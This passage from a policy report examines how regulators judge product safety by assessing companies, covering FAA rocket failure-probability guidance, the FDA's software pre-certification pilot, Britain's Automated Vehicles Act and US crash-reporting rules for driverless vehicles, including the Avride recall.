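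The result depends on how much weight the old flights get. Suppose an analyst gives full weight to the 14 launches of the highest-risk newcomers, using the statistical distribution from the FAA's example. A new rocket in that group would still have an estimated failure probability of 62% after two successes, and it would need 23 straight successes to get below 28%. That seems too harsh, since other companies' failures would count as heavily as the rocket's own flights. The draft sensibly lets operators weight flights between 0 and 1 for similarity, but someone still has to choose the weight.

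It also includes a check for estimates that have become too optimistic. After a failure, the operator counts the flights since the previous failure. If the predicted failure rate was 8% and the two failures came within eight flights of each other, the operator should reconsider its method.

The FAA and the software researchers Littlewood and Strigini disagree about repairs. Under the FAA's draft, ordinary fixes after an accident and refinements to guidance software generally leave a rocket's record intact. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad repairs gives an assessor of a driverless vehicle reason to be stricter. A new propulsion system, a meaningful change in size, a new developer or a switch from piloted to autonomous control can make a rocket's old record less relevant or irrelevant. So can combining stages and a guidance system from an operator's earlier rockets into a vehicle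 that has never flown as a whole.

Cross and Vesely use a more precise method, crediting a new product with past experience part by part. Their hypothetical rocket starts with a 13.4% chance of failing on its first flight. It reuses solid motors and upper-stage engines that have done well on other rockets, so they credit these parts with five earlier flights. They give no credit to the first-stage engine, which is new, or to the avionics, because the software will be unique to this rocket. The rocket's chance of failing on its first flight falls to about 9%.

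The shuttle company could do the same, claiming credit for any brakes it reuses but little or none for its retrained software.

Cross and Vesely also give credit for the company's work before launch. They estimate that the chance of failure would fall from about 1 in 7 to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. They would apply the lower figure to the first flight if the company's safety programme had found and fixed every hidden defect, but would make no reduction for an average programme. The scale is useful, but placing a company on it is a judgement, and no company can be certain that it has found every defect.

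### Culture, staff and independent review

The FAA's draft guidance covers how applicants should decide which earlier rockets were similar to their own. They should consider how mature each developer's safety programme was, including the independence and authority of its safety staff, its audits and training, how often personnel changed, and its safety culture. They should also consider how far an independent organisation had checked the earlier missions.

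A rocket developer that follows a "fail fast, fail forward" approach launches early and finds many faults in flight. The FAA observes that such rockets generally fail more often at first than those from a more traditional programme, which tries to remove weaknesses before launch. The developer's later rockets may still be reliable, so its early failures are a poor guide to how it will do later. This approach can be reasonable for a rocket flying over an empty sea, but a council would be unlikely to accept it for a shuttle operating beside a school.

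Some evidence supports looking at people as well as machinery. In *Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems Predicated on Human Causal Factors*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding reviewed databases of past launch failures and found that most root causes were faulty human interactions rather than unreliable components. But records of failures cannot show how often the same mistakes occurred before successful launches, which someone would need to know to use those mistakes as a predictor.

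Safety culture is even harder to test. An analyst can look up whether a company had built a rocket before, but outsiders rarely know how its managers responded when engineers raised concerns. The FAA concedes that limited insight into past organisations may make them difficult to analyse thoroughly, and suggests using indirect evidence, such as what customers and launch sites required of them. The criteria are plausible, but a company that claims credit for its safety culture should expect closer questioning than one that claims credit for a proven engine.

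The guidance still appears to be a draft. The FAA's notice of the draft, *Probability of Failure* (2025), invited comments until 24 September 2025. In April 2026 the agency's list of issued guidance, *Commercial Space Advisory Circulars (ACs)*, still did not include it, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. Even a final version would be voluntary, because applicants may propose other ways to meet the rule.

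Section 450.131, the FAA's rule on failure probability, may change. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee (2018) reported complaints that the launch regulations of the time did not distinguish "mature" operators from "startups". The *Recommendation Report* (2026) of a later FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, with industry and government members, recommended reworking the section "to reflect practice". The FAA has since proposed other changes to its launch rules, but the main ones listed in the US Department of Transportation's October 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*, do not concern failure probability. Neither do the three November proposals described in Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that a broader overhaul of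 licensing is due in 2027.

### Luck and survival

A good record partly reflects luck, and luck does not carry over to the next product. Suppose half of all new companies build rockets that fail 10% of the time, and the other half build rockets that fail 50% of the time. About 53% of the companies would succeed on both of their first two launches and so count as experienced under the FAA's 2005 definition. Nearly a quarter of these experienced companies would be ones that build the less reliable rockets, and 19% of the experienced companies' next launches would fail. Requiring five successes in a row would cut the share of less reliable companies among those that qualify to about 5%.

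This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It also makes companies with bad records appear to improve. In the same example, only 48% of companies that failed twice would fail on their third launch. If a regulator had inspected each of them after the second failure, about half would succeed next time, and the inspections would seem to have worked even if they had changed nothing.

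Survival also complicates the comparison, because a company whose first rockets explode may run out of money before it builds another model. The experienced group therefore contains the companies that lasted. An insurer who only wants to predict the next launch may not care why those companies do better, but a regulator should. A new company with equally good engineers deserves more credit than it would get from its lack of a record if the survivors were better from the start, but not if they improved by learning from their own launches.

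Trucking offers more data. The US government scores trucking companies on roadside inspections and crashes to decide which ones need attention. *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a National Academies panel's review of the scores, found the overall method defensible but concluded that much of it rested on expert judgement that had not been tested enough against data. It recommended a statistical model with firmer foundations. The council's task is harder, because the shuttle company is changing both its vehicle and its route, whereas a trucking company mostly runs similar lorries on similar roads from one year to the next.

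The developer's staff may also have changed. A company keeps its record when its engineers leave, and a new rival that hires them starts without one. The council should therefore ask how many of the people who designed, tested and maintained the old shuttle are working on the new one, and whether any of them has run a vehicle in snow.

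## Laws and pilots that assess the company itself

The FAA uses a rocket builder's history to help estimate the probability that its rocket will fail. Two other authorities have tried to judge companies directly. From 2017 to 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, piloted a scheme under which well-run software companies would face less review of each product. Britain's 2024 law on self-driving vehicles requires the company and its vehicle to pass separate tests.

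### Certifying the makers of medical software

Some software is itself a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours in a scan. The FDA reviews these programs under a 1976 legal framework that sorts devices into three classes, each with set requirements. The framework suits a hip implant, whose design may stay the same for years. But a software company may release a new version every few weeks, and if it must wait for a review before fixing a fault, patients keep using the faulty version.

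In *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), its final report on the pilot, the FDA bases the case for approving developers on three premises:

- A company that consistently applies good processes for developing, monitoring and maintaining software will produce safe and effective software.
- Some of the paperwork for each device describes processes that the company uses for all its devices.
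- Rules that keep those processes good all the time can work better than checking them again for every device.

The second premise is hard to dispute. If a company tracks faults the same way for five products, a reviewer learns nothing new from the fifth description of the process. The scheme depended much more on the first premise.

The FDA planned to appraise the company first. If the company did well, the agency would review its new products more briefly and then monitor how they performed in use, with data from the company. For some low-risk products, the appraisal might replace the review.

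The nine companies in the FDA's pilot were Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA stopped at nine because American agencies need approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more parties the same questions.

For each "excellence appraisal", FDA staff visited the company or met remotely with its software and security engineers, clinical staff, customer service and human resources. The appraisal covered twelve elements, including leadership, transparency, risk management, testing and maintenance after release. The FDA noticed that companies differed in maturity. Some could show only that they followed their written procedures. Others could also show which measurements they used to keep a device safe, and the most mature could give examples of changes they had made because of those measurements. The council could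 ask the shuttle company for one such example.

The FDA also collected 250 indicators and metrics and sorted the common ones into nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (replacing a new version with the old one). It found such data more informative than written procedures alone. However, a high count of rollbacks, like a high count of near misses, may only mean that a company notices problems quickly.

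The FDA tested the scheme in two ways. In the retrospective test, staff re-examined software the agency had already reviewed and considered how a summary of an appraisal might replace some of the usual documents. They concluded that the summary should either state only that the company was precertified, which reviewers would accept without looking further, or give a detailed report for reviewers to study along with the device. High-level summaries between these extremes worked worst and "prompted more questions than they answered", particularly among reviewers with no first-hand experience of the appraisals.

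A reviewer who receives a short summary learns that someone else was satisfied, but doesn't get the evidence needed to check whether they should have been. The bare statement avoids follow-up questions only because nobody is allowed to ask them, so it is no more reliable than the appraisal behind it. Outside medicine, a council that receives a two-page summary of an audit is in much the same position as the FDA's reviewers.

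In the prospective test, volunteers applied to market new devices by the De Novo route, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no close equivalent on the market. The FDA decided each application through its ordinary review. It planned to compare that review with a mock package, made from an appraisal and a shortened product review, to see whether the package would have been enough for a decision. The FDA later decided that this was not the best way to test the scheme. Its final report contains no count of how often the mock package and the ordinary review led to the same decision.

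### What the law prevented and what nobody showed

The FDA concluded that the scheme was impractical under existing law. The agency could not make participants provide more information than the law already required. They volunteered a good deal of it, but in forms that were hard to compare. Because there were only nine companies and one permitted route to market, few devices were available for testing. Approving a device through the De Novo route also sets rules for all later devices of the same kind, so rules written for a company in the pilot would have applied to competitors that nobody had appraised.

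New legislation could have removed these obstacles, but the FDA still would not have known whether companies with good appraisals make safer products. To learn this, it would have had to score companies against fixed criteria, follow their products for years, and compare the product failures of high and low scorers. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria, because the agency was using them to work out what the criteria should be. The companies had also volunteered, so they probably included no badly run company for comparison.

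Nine companies would have been too few anyway to test whether a ranking predicts recalls. If the FDA had ranked them at random and two had later recalled a dangerous product, there would have been a one-in-six chance that both were among the bottom four.

Apart from the question of its legal powers, the FDA found that an appraisal could not replace the review of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It also needed more work to identify the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. This makes sense, since a company can record every complaint promptly and still sell a program that misses tumours in patients unlike those in its training data.

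The scheme had critics from early on. In 2018, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to the FDA to question its legal authority for the scheme and ask how it would protect patients. Another concern is that, according to the agency's report, the FDA refined the appraisal with the participating companies, so those companies helped design a test they might later have to pass.

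The FDA said that a new scheme could supplement the existing routes to market instead of replacing them. Supporters can also reply that regulators ordinarily review a product once, while continuing data could reveal a problem after thousands of people have used it. That is a good reason to monitor products after release, but a regulator can do so without reviewing them less beforehand.

In December 2022, three months after the report, Congress gave the FDA the narrower power to authorise a company's plan for future changes to a particular device, including how the company will test them. The company can then make those changes without submitting a new application each time. The agency issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. These plans address much of the original complaint about speed without requiring the FDA to certify the company.

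### Britain's two tests

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers self-driving vehicles in England, Scotland and Wales, separates the assessment of the vehicle from that of the company. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if it is designed to drive itself and can do so safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. The transport secretary judges this for particular places and circumstances, so the redesigned shuttle might pass for the dry loop but fail for the route with snow and trams.

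Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass. If nobody on board can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown. One company can hold both roles. The Act requires the rules for each to aim to ensure that its holder is of good repute, in good financial standing and able to carry out its duties competently.

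The Act also in effect imposes a duty of candour. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds such information when the rules or an official notice require disclosure. This applies even to companies still seeking authorisation. Information counts as relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

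Individuals can also be liable for these offences. The rules may require a company to nominate a person to answer for its safety information. That person is guilty along with the company unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who agreed to the deception is guilty too. This is probably the most valuable part of the Act for an outside assessor. But the offence of withholding covers only information that somebody has required, so a company could lawfully withhold a near miss if the reporting rules didn't require it to report one.

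For lesser failures, Parliament let the government change, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, and suspend one on suspicion while it makes enquiries. The government can also order a company to correct a problem, fine it, or make it compensate road users for loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance. Road users here include people carrying out legal duties on the road, so a fire service could presumably seek redress if a shuttle unlawfully blocked its fire engine.

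The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents, including near misses, without assigning blame. They can demand information, search premises (usually with a warrant), and require the police to let them interview a witness first. The inspectors are civil servants who do not answer to the company, but the transport secretary both appoints them and authorises the vehicles. An inspector may therefore have to report that the minister's own department approved a dangerous vehicle.

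### What counts as good repute

The Act does not define good repute. In *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the Department for Transport asked the public what it should consider when assessing good repute. The idea comes from the licensing of bus and lorry operators, who lose their good repute if, for example, they have unspent convictions for serious offences.

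For the entity responsible for the vehicle, the department suggested looking at criminal convictions, disciplinary action by professional or regulatory bodies, and character references. For operators, it also suggested checking whether they had misled regulators anywhere in the world or failed to follow their directions. That history bears most directly on whether an assessor can trust the company's other evidence, so it would make sense to check it for both roles. Character references are much weaker evidence if the applicant chooses who writes them.

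None of the suggested evidence of good repute concerns the safety of the company's earlier vehicles. Good repute here means honesty and lawfulness, and most companies should meet that standard. Leaving out past safety may be wise, since a company's past products are an uncertain guide to its next one, but it means that passing is only weak evidence that the new vehicle is safe.

The department links financial standing to safety because the responsible company must be able to pay for software updates throughout the vehicle's life. Good engineering does not guarantee that a company will have the money. Pear Therapeutics, for example, was one of the nine companies in the FDA's pilot and filed for bankruptcy in April 2023. To show competence, a company might submit a documented safety management system that defines who is responsible for what.

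Nobody has taken these tests yet, because the government cannot authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its ten principles concern the vehicle, which should, for example, obey traffic law, anticipate hazards and interact safely with emergency services. The vehicle must at least match the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The department left out company duties such as updating software and cooperating with investigations, reasoning that other parts of the regime cover them.

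The draft also limits how far a company can rely on a record from abroad. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, and the drivers should sufficiently represent unimpaired, attentive, law-abiding British drivers. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports that operators had based their safety claims on studies in American cities. The committee was not convinced that the results would apply to London's complex roads.

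The consultation on the principles closed on 9 September 2026. The industry body ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The government plans to put the principles before Parliament in 2027, according to Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The full framework is expected in late 2027, according to a minister's letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026). Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) notes that the government had not responded to the call for evidence by late July 2026, so the meaning of good repute was still undecided then.

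A separate permit scheme for driverless passenger services has been in force since 15 May 2026. In London, the city's transport authority must consent before the government grants a permit for a taxi-like service. Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers there in September, but under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a driver in the seat. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that no operator in London had completed the first stage of the driverless permit process by then.

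### A substitute or an extra condition

The FDA wanted a good company assessment to replace part of the product review, while Britain requires a company assessment in addition to the vehicle's test. The difference matters most when the company assessment is wrong. Suppose a product review catches 90% of dangerous vehicles and a company assessment catches 50%. If the company assessment replaced the review entirely, half of the dangerous vehicles would get through. If vehicles had to pass both, only 5% of the dangerous ones would get through, assuming the two checks' errors were independent.

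The company and product assessments probably would not be fully independent of each other, because both rely on information from the company. A company that falsified its test results might pass both, which is why the offences for giving false information matter. A mistaken company approval could also affect every product the company sells, whereas a mistaken product approval affects only one.

Adding a condition can also keep safe vehicles off the road. If each check independently rejected 10% of safe vehicles, the two together would reject 19%. Some of those vehicles might have been safer than the human drivers they would have replaced. An extra company test is therefore easiest to justify when it costs little and rejects few honest applicants, as should be true of a check for convictions and past deception.

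The FDA's final proposal lies between these extremes. It would use a company appraisal to shorten product reviews, but keep the parts of the review that depend on the device, such as clinical performance. Relying on the appraisal is reasonable for information that is the same across products. The shuttle company could describe its fault-logging system once for both cities, but it would still have to show that the new vehicle can detect a child in the snow.

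### Newcomers

Assessing companies can favour established ones, whether or not their products are safer. Under the FDA's scheme, a company with years of data on complaints and defects would have found it easier to demonstrate excellence than a new one. Faster reviews would then have helped it release more products and collect more data. The pilot did include smaller organisations, such as Tidepool, a non-profit that makes diabetes software.

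A good repute test may favour a new company, which has no convictions and has never misled a regulator, over an older one with a long and mostly decent history. A company with a bad record might exploit this by closing and starting again under another name. The Department for Transport has suggested checking senior and associated people as well, which would make that harder.

Money is likely to be a bigger obstacle for newcomers. The Department for Transport says the operator requirements should be proportionate, so that they do not discourage new entrants or compromise safety. It suggests matching the financial test for the entity responsible for the vehicle to the scale of the deployment, and accepting an overdraft or insurance in place of cash. That seems fair, since a company with two shuttles needs less money for repairs and compensation than one with two thousand.

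The same leniency would be wrong for the vehicle's test. A small fleet causes less total harm than a large one with the same crash rate, but each of its shuttles is just as dangerous to pedestrians. A regulator that wants to help newcomers could instead accept other evidence of competence, such as their engineers' previous work, or let them expand in stages.

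## How crashes, failures and near misses are reported

The effect of Britain's duty of candour will depend on what its reporting rules cover. The United States has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. Before then, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had few sources of timely crash reports, and these varied by manufacturer, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

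NHTSA imposes this requirement through a Standing General Order, which it serves on named companies. The order covers automated driving systems, including the software in robotaxis and driverless shuttles, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. It also covers "Level 2" systems, which steer and control the speed of an ordinary car while a human driver stays attentive. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

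### One crash and its deadlines

Suppose the redesigned shuttle is running in an American city and knocks a cyclist off her bicycle, but she gets up and rides away. The company must still report the crash within five calendar days of hearing about it, because the shuttle struck somebody outside a car. The same deadline applies if anyone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle has to be towed away.

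If the shuttle scrapes the van instead, the report is due by the 15th of the following month. The company must report any crash likely to cause more than $1,000 of damage. Below that amount, it must still report the crash if the shuttle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. But if a car rolls into the stationary shuttle and does $600 of damage, nobody has to report it to NHTSA.

A crash can be reportable if the driving software was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't exclude a crash because the software handed over control at the last moment. The vehicle doesn't have to touch anything. If a shuttle swerves and another car hits a lamp post while avoiding it, the crash must be reported as long as someone alleges that the shuttle contributed.

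A company has "notice" of a crash when it receives information about it from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not it has checked the facts. First reports are therefore often incomplete. The company must send an update if it learns something important, but it doesn't have to seek out new information. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

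Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly notable crash. The amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold and ended most duplicate reporting by different companies. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA kept the order unchanged after considering fourteen public comments. It plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

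In California, the company would also have to report to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). For years, the DMV's best-known measure was the disengagement, which occurs when the software gives up control or a test driver takes over. Companies testing vehicles had to report disengagements every year and collisions within ten days. But a company could lower its disengagement count by telling test drivers to intervene less or by testing on easier roads.

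California's DMV changed its rules on 28 April 2026, in what the California State Assembly (2026) calls the most significant update since 2018. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists new data that companies must report on system failures, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. The duties vary by type of permit, according to Inside Global Tech. Since 1 July, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

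California's new data should include more near misses than the federal reports do. The data still need interpretation, because a vehicle may brake hard correctly for a child who runs into the road or needlessly for a plastic bag.

### How sixteen crashes became a recall

Avride, a developer of self-driving cars, began carrying passengers in Dallas through Uber's app on 3 December 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes 16 crashes of its vehicles in Dallas and Austin, all with the software driving and an operator in the driver's seat. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury, so few would have attracted much attention on their own.

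NHTSA staff watched videos of all 16 and saw the same kinds of mistakes recur. Cars changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, or directly into them. They failed to slow for stopped or slow-moving traffic and hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. On 6 May 2026, the agency opened a preliminary evaluation, an early stage of a defect investigation.

Avride replied that a trained operator had supervised the vehicle in every case, that most speeds were low, and that other road users had triggered many of the events (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026). The Machine Record, an online register of such incidents, notes the company's claim that incidents had become steadily less frequent relative to mileage. That may be true, but the federal crash reports don't include the mileage needed to check it. The operators' presence is not very reassuring either, since they were there to prevent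 crashes and the cars still crashed.

NHTSA asked Avride for more information on 26 June. According to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company then reassessed the incidents as a group, along with its records of disengagements and near misses. On 13 August, its safety team identified a defect. The software could make a vehicle veer or merge into the next lane without enough room, and with too little warning for the operator to react. Avride filed a recall of 223 vehicles six days later.

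Avride's August recall of 223 cars mostly documented a repair the company had already made, and the cars did not go back to a workshop. Avride had released three software updates between January and March, and says the last of them had reached every affected vehicle by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its evaluation. In August it was also installing a new collision warning for operators.

The federal evaluation made Avride examine all the incidents as a group and declare publicly that its software had been defective, but it cannot be credited with the main repair. The crash reports signaled a problem, but the more informative evidence, including the near misses, was in Avride's own files, and the company had no duty to report it until NHTSA asked.

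The recall report also leaves some questions open. It covers sideways movements but not the failures to slow down or avoid stationary objects, which NHTSA had also listed. Avride states that the evaluation cited 21 incidents, while the agency's opening document has 16. The June request may have added the other five. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) describes the affected versions as those before the first of the three updates, whereas Avride credits all three with solving the problem. Anyone calculating a crash rate for the repaired software would need to know which is right.

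### Why the safer company may have more reports

NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. When commenters asked for more of this data, NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning system, not a way to compare companies, and that the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. This fairly describes the agency's own needs, but the reports are public and people will use them to compare companies anyway.

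Suppose two companies run driverless shuttles. The first drives 10 million miles in a year and has 40 reportable crashes. Its vehicles record everything, so it reports all 40. The second drives 2 million miles and has 20 reportable crashes, but it notices and reports only 12. The first company looks worse in the public files because it has more than three times as many reported crashes, even though it had fewer crashes per mile.

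Dividing by mileage reverses the order, with 4 reported crashes per million miles for the first company and 6 for the second. The second company's reported rate is still below its true rate of 10. If it had noticed only 6 of its 20 crashes, its reported rate would have been 3, and it would have looked safer than the first company even after the adjustment. A council therefore needs both the mileage and an outside check on missed crashes, such as police records or insurance claims.

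Companies sometimes miss crashes, including fatal ones. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, cites a federal investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. Ford learned of the first, in San Antonio, from a social media post two weeks after the crash. It learned of the second, in Philadelphia, when investigators contacted it a month after the crash. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed the data collection to transmit crash information.

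Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its vehicles to be required to find their crashes. NHTSA answered that its definition of notice already covers information from any source. But a company that receives no information still has nothing to report, even if it could easily have collected some. This problem should be smaller for robotaxis, which usually record far more data than privately owned cars and whose operators watch them closely.

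Different reporting thresholds also distort comparisons. NHTSA expects about 5,425 crash reports a year for automated driving systems and 3,704 for Level 2 systems, even though far more vehicles have Level 2 systems. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association, says a Level 2 feature was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. But companies have to report a Level 2 crash only if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, inflates an air bag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user being struck. They may have to report a robotaxi crash even if it only scrapes a bumper.

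The reporting thresholds also changed in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date might only mean that companies no longer had to report some minor crashes.

Duplicates are easier to correct. NHTSA's document on Avride lists 18 reports for the 16 crashes, because one crash has an original report and two updates. Counting every report as a crash would overstate the total by an eighth. To prevent this, the agency gives each incident an identifier, but it warns that matching reports to incidents can fail if, for example, a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong.

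### What companies may keep from the public

A company can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. The agency receives all three but withholds them from the public while its chief counsel considers the request.

In a crash report, a council would most want to see the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Without the version, the council can't tell whether the crash involved the software now on offer. Tesla withheld the narratives of its first robotaxi crashes in Austin in 2025. Without the narrative, a report may show that a car hit a fixed object, but not the events that led to it.

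The case for confidentiality is that a detailed narrative could show competitors how the software detects objects and makes decisions, and that a company may write more frankly for a regulator than for the public. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical information deserves protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA says that federal law prevents it from releasing genuine trade secrets, and tells companies to mark only the words they need to protect.

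Consumer Reports has the better argument about most of the narrative. An account of which vehicle moved where and what it hit reveals very little about the engineering, and a police report often contains the same facts. Redaction prevents researchers and other cities from learning from the crash, though NHTSA can still investigate.

The public narrative is also only the company's account. Some commenters wanted reports to be independently verified, but NHTSA rejected this because it would make reporting slower and more burdensome. The agency does compare reports with police records, news stories and complaints, but these checks may not reveal an omission quickly, as when the robotaxi company Cruise left out a crucial fact about a 2023 crash.

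The Alliance for Automotive Innovation also objects to the amount of reporting. NHTSA estimates that the order takes companies 19,208 hours a year, at a labour cost of about $2.4 million, or about $22,000 per company. The Alliance calls this too low, because a manufacturer has to examine every crash it hears about to find the few it must report. It notes that companies sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 crash claims and notices a year from 2018 to 2022 under a separate programme, though many of those crashes did not involve driver assistance.

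The Alliance would drop Level 2 systems from the order. It would also exclude minor damage, since even a small bump can cost more than $1,000 to repair on a vehicle covered in sensors, and count only crashes in which the system was on during the 5 seconds before the crash, as under a European rule, instead of the 30 seconds before. NHTSA replied that Level 2 reports had informed many investigations, and that the longer period allows for the handover between software and driver and for confusion about which of them is in control.

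The Alliance is probably right that the official estimate leaves out some of the work. But even ten times that estimate would be $24 million a year, spread over more than a hundred companies, which seems a reasonable price for finding defects early. The Alliance's complaint that the data lack context is stronger, but none of the specific changes it recommends would add mileage, the most obvious missing context.

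### Blocked fire engines

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless-vehicle developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency crews. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called this unacceptable and told developers to focus on fixing it.

The federal crash reports could have captured only part of this pattern. Under the order, an event counts as a crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for five minutes without touching it has therefore not crashed, even if the engine is on its way to a fire. Six weeks before the letter, NHTSA had refused to make companies report near misses because of the extra burden.

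NHTSA did not say how many cases it had documented or where it had learned of them. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency also named no incidents or companies. The article's examples come from local news and videos. In one, from late May, a Waymo robotaxi partially blocked fire trucks on their way to an apartment fire in Dallas. San Francisco's 74 cases came from its fire department. Firefighters have good reason to report a blocked road, but a robotaxi company may regard the same event as a cautious stop.

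Without the number of incidents and the miles driven, nobody outside NHTSA can tell whether the vehicles were getting worse or there were just more of them. NHTSA will need an incident rate to find out whether the developers' repairs have worked, although it could conclude without one that a vehicle should not block an ambulance.

Other hazards reach the regulator without a crash report. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) on Tesla's robotaxis concerns a petition, received in September, alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos, and the agency opened a review in October to decide whether to grant the petition. The allegation remains unproven. If it is true, the speeding could continue for months before it led to a reportable event, such as a robotaxi hitting a child.

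California's new rules come closer to covering these cases. A robotaxi that stalls in front of a fire engine could appear in the data on immobilised vehicles, and a police officer who sees one speeding past a school can issue a notice. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that local officials can also keep driverless vehicles out of an area during an emergency. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a federal plan to define the driving behaviours that automated vehicles must master, with tests to measure them. NHTSA hopes to finish those rules before the current presidential term ends.

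### Reporting in medicine and aviation

Makers of medical devices have to report some near misses. Under the FDA's rules, a manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The usual deadline is 30 days. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

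Hospitals must also report device problems, so the FDA doesn't depend entirely on the company that made the device. A similar rule for driverless vehicles might require fire departments to report when the vehicles block fire engines. MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, shares the main weaknesses of the crash reports. It doesn't record how often people use each device, many events go unreported, and a report does not prove that the device was at fault.

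This reporting system works poorly for software that interprets scans. A nurse will notice when a pump stops, but if a program misses a tumour, the patient may not find out for a year, and the doctor who read the same scan may never suspect the software. The program may also have worked as designed, so nobody thinks of the error as a malfunction. An AI device with no reports in MAUDE may be very safe, or its users may not have recognised its mistakes.

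Aviation has a separate system for mistakes that might be known only to the people involved. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can send confidential accounts to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes details that could identify anyone before it shares the lessons. The FAA generally does not penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

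Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. This makes it easier for them to admit that they misheard an instruction or nearly landed on the wrong runway. However, the reports are unsuitable for judging a company, because confidentiality prevents outsiders from adding up the reports about one airline. Reporting is also voluntary, so a rise in reports could mean more errors or more trust in the system.

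A city could require public reports of driverless shuttle crashes and blocked roads, and provide a confidential channel for everything else. In aviation, pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence. A driverless shuttle has no pilot, but its remote operators, test drivers and mechanics see many of the near misses. Because they depend on the shuttle company for their jobs, they would need to be able to report to someone outside it.

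## Crash rates of driverless fleets compared with human drivers

Among the major robotaxi operators, only Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, voluntarily discloses the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Almost everything known about driverless crash rates therefore concerns Waymo.

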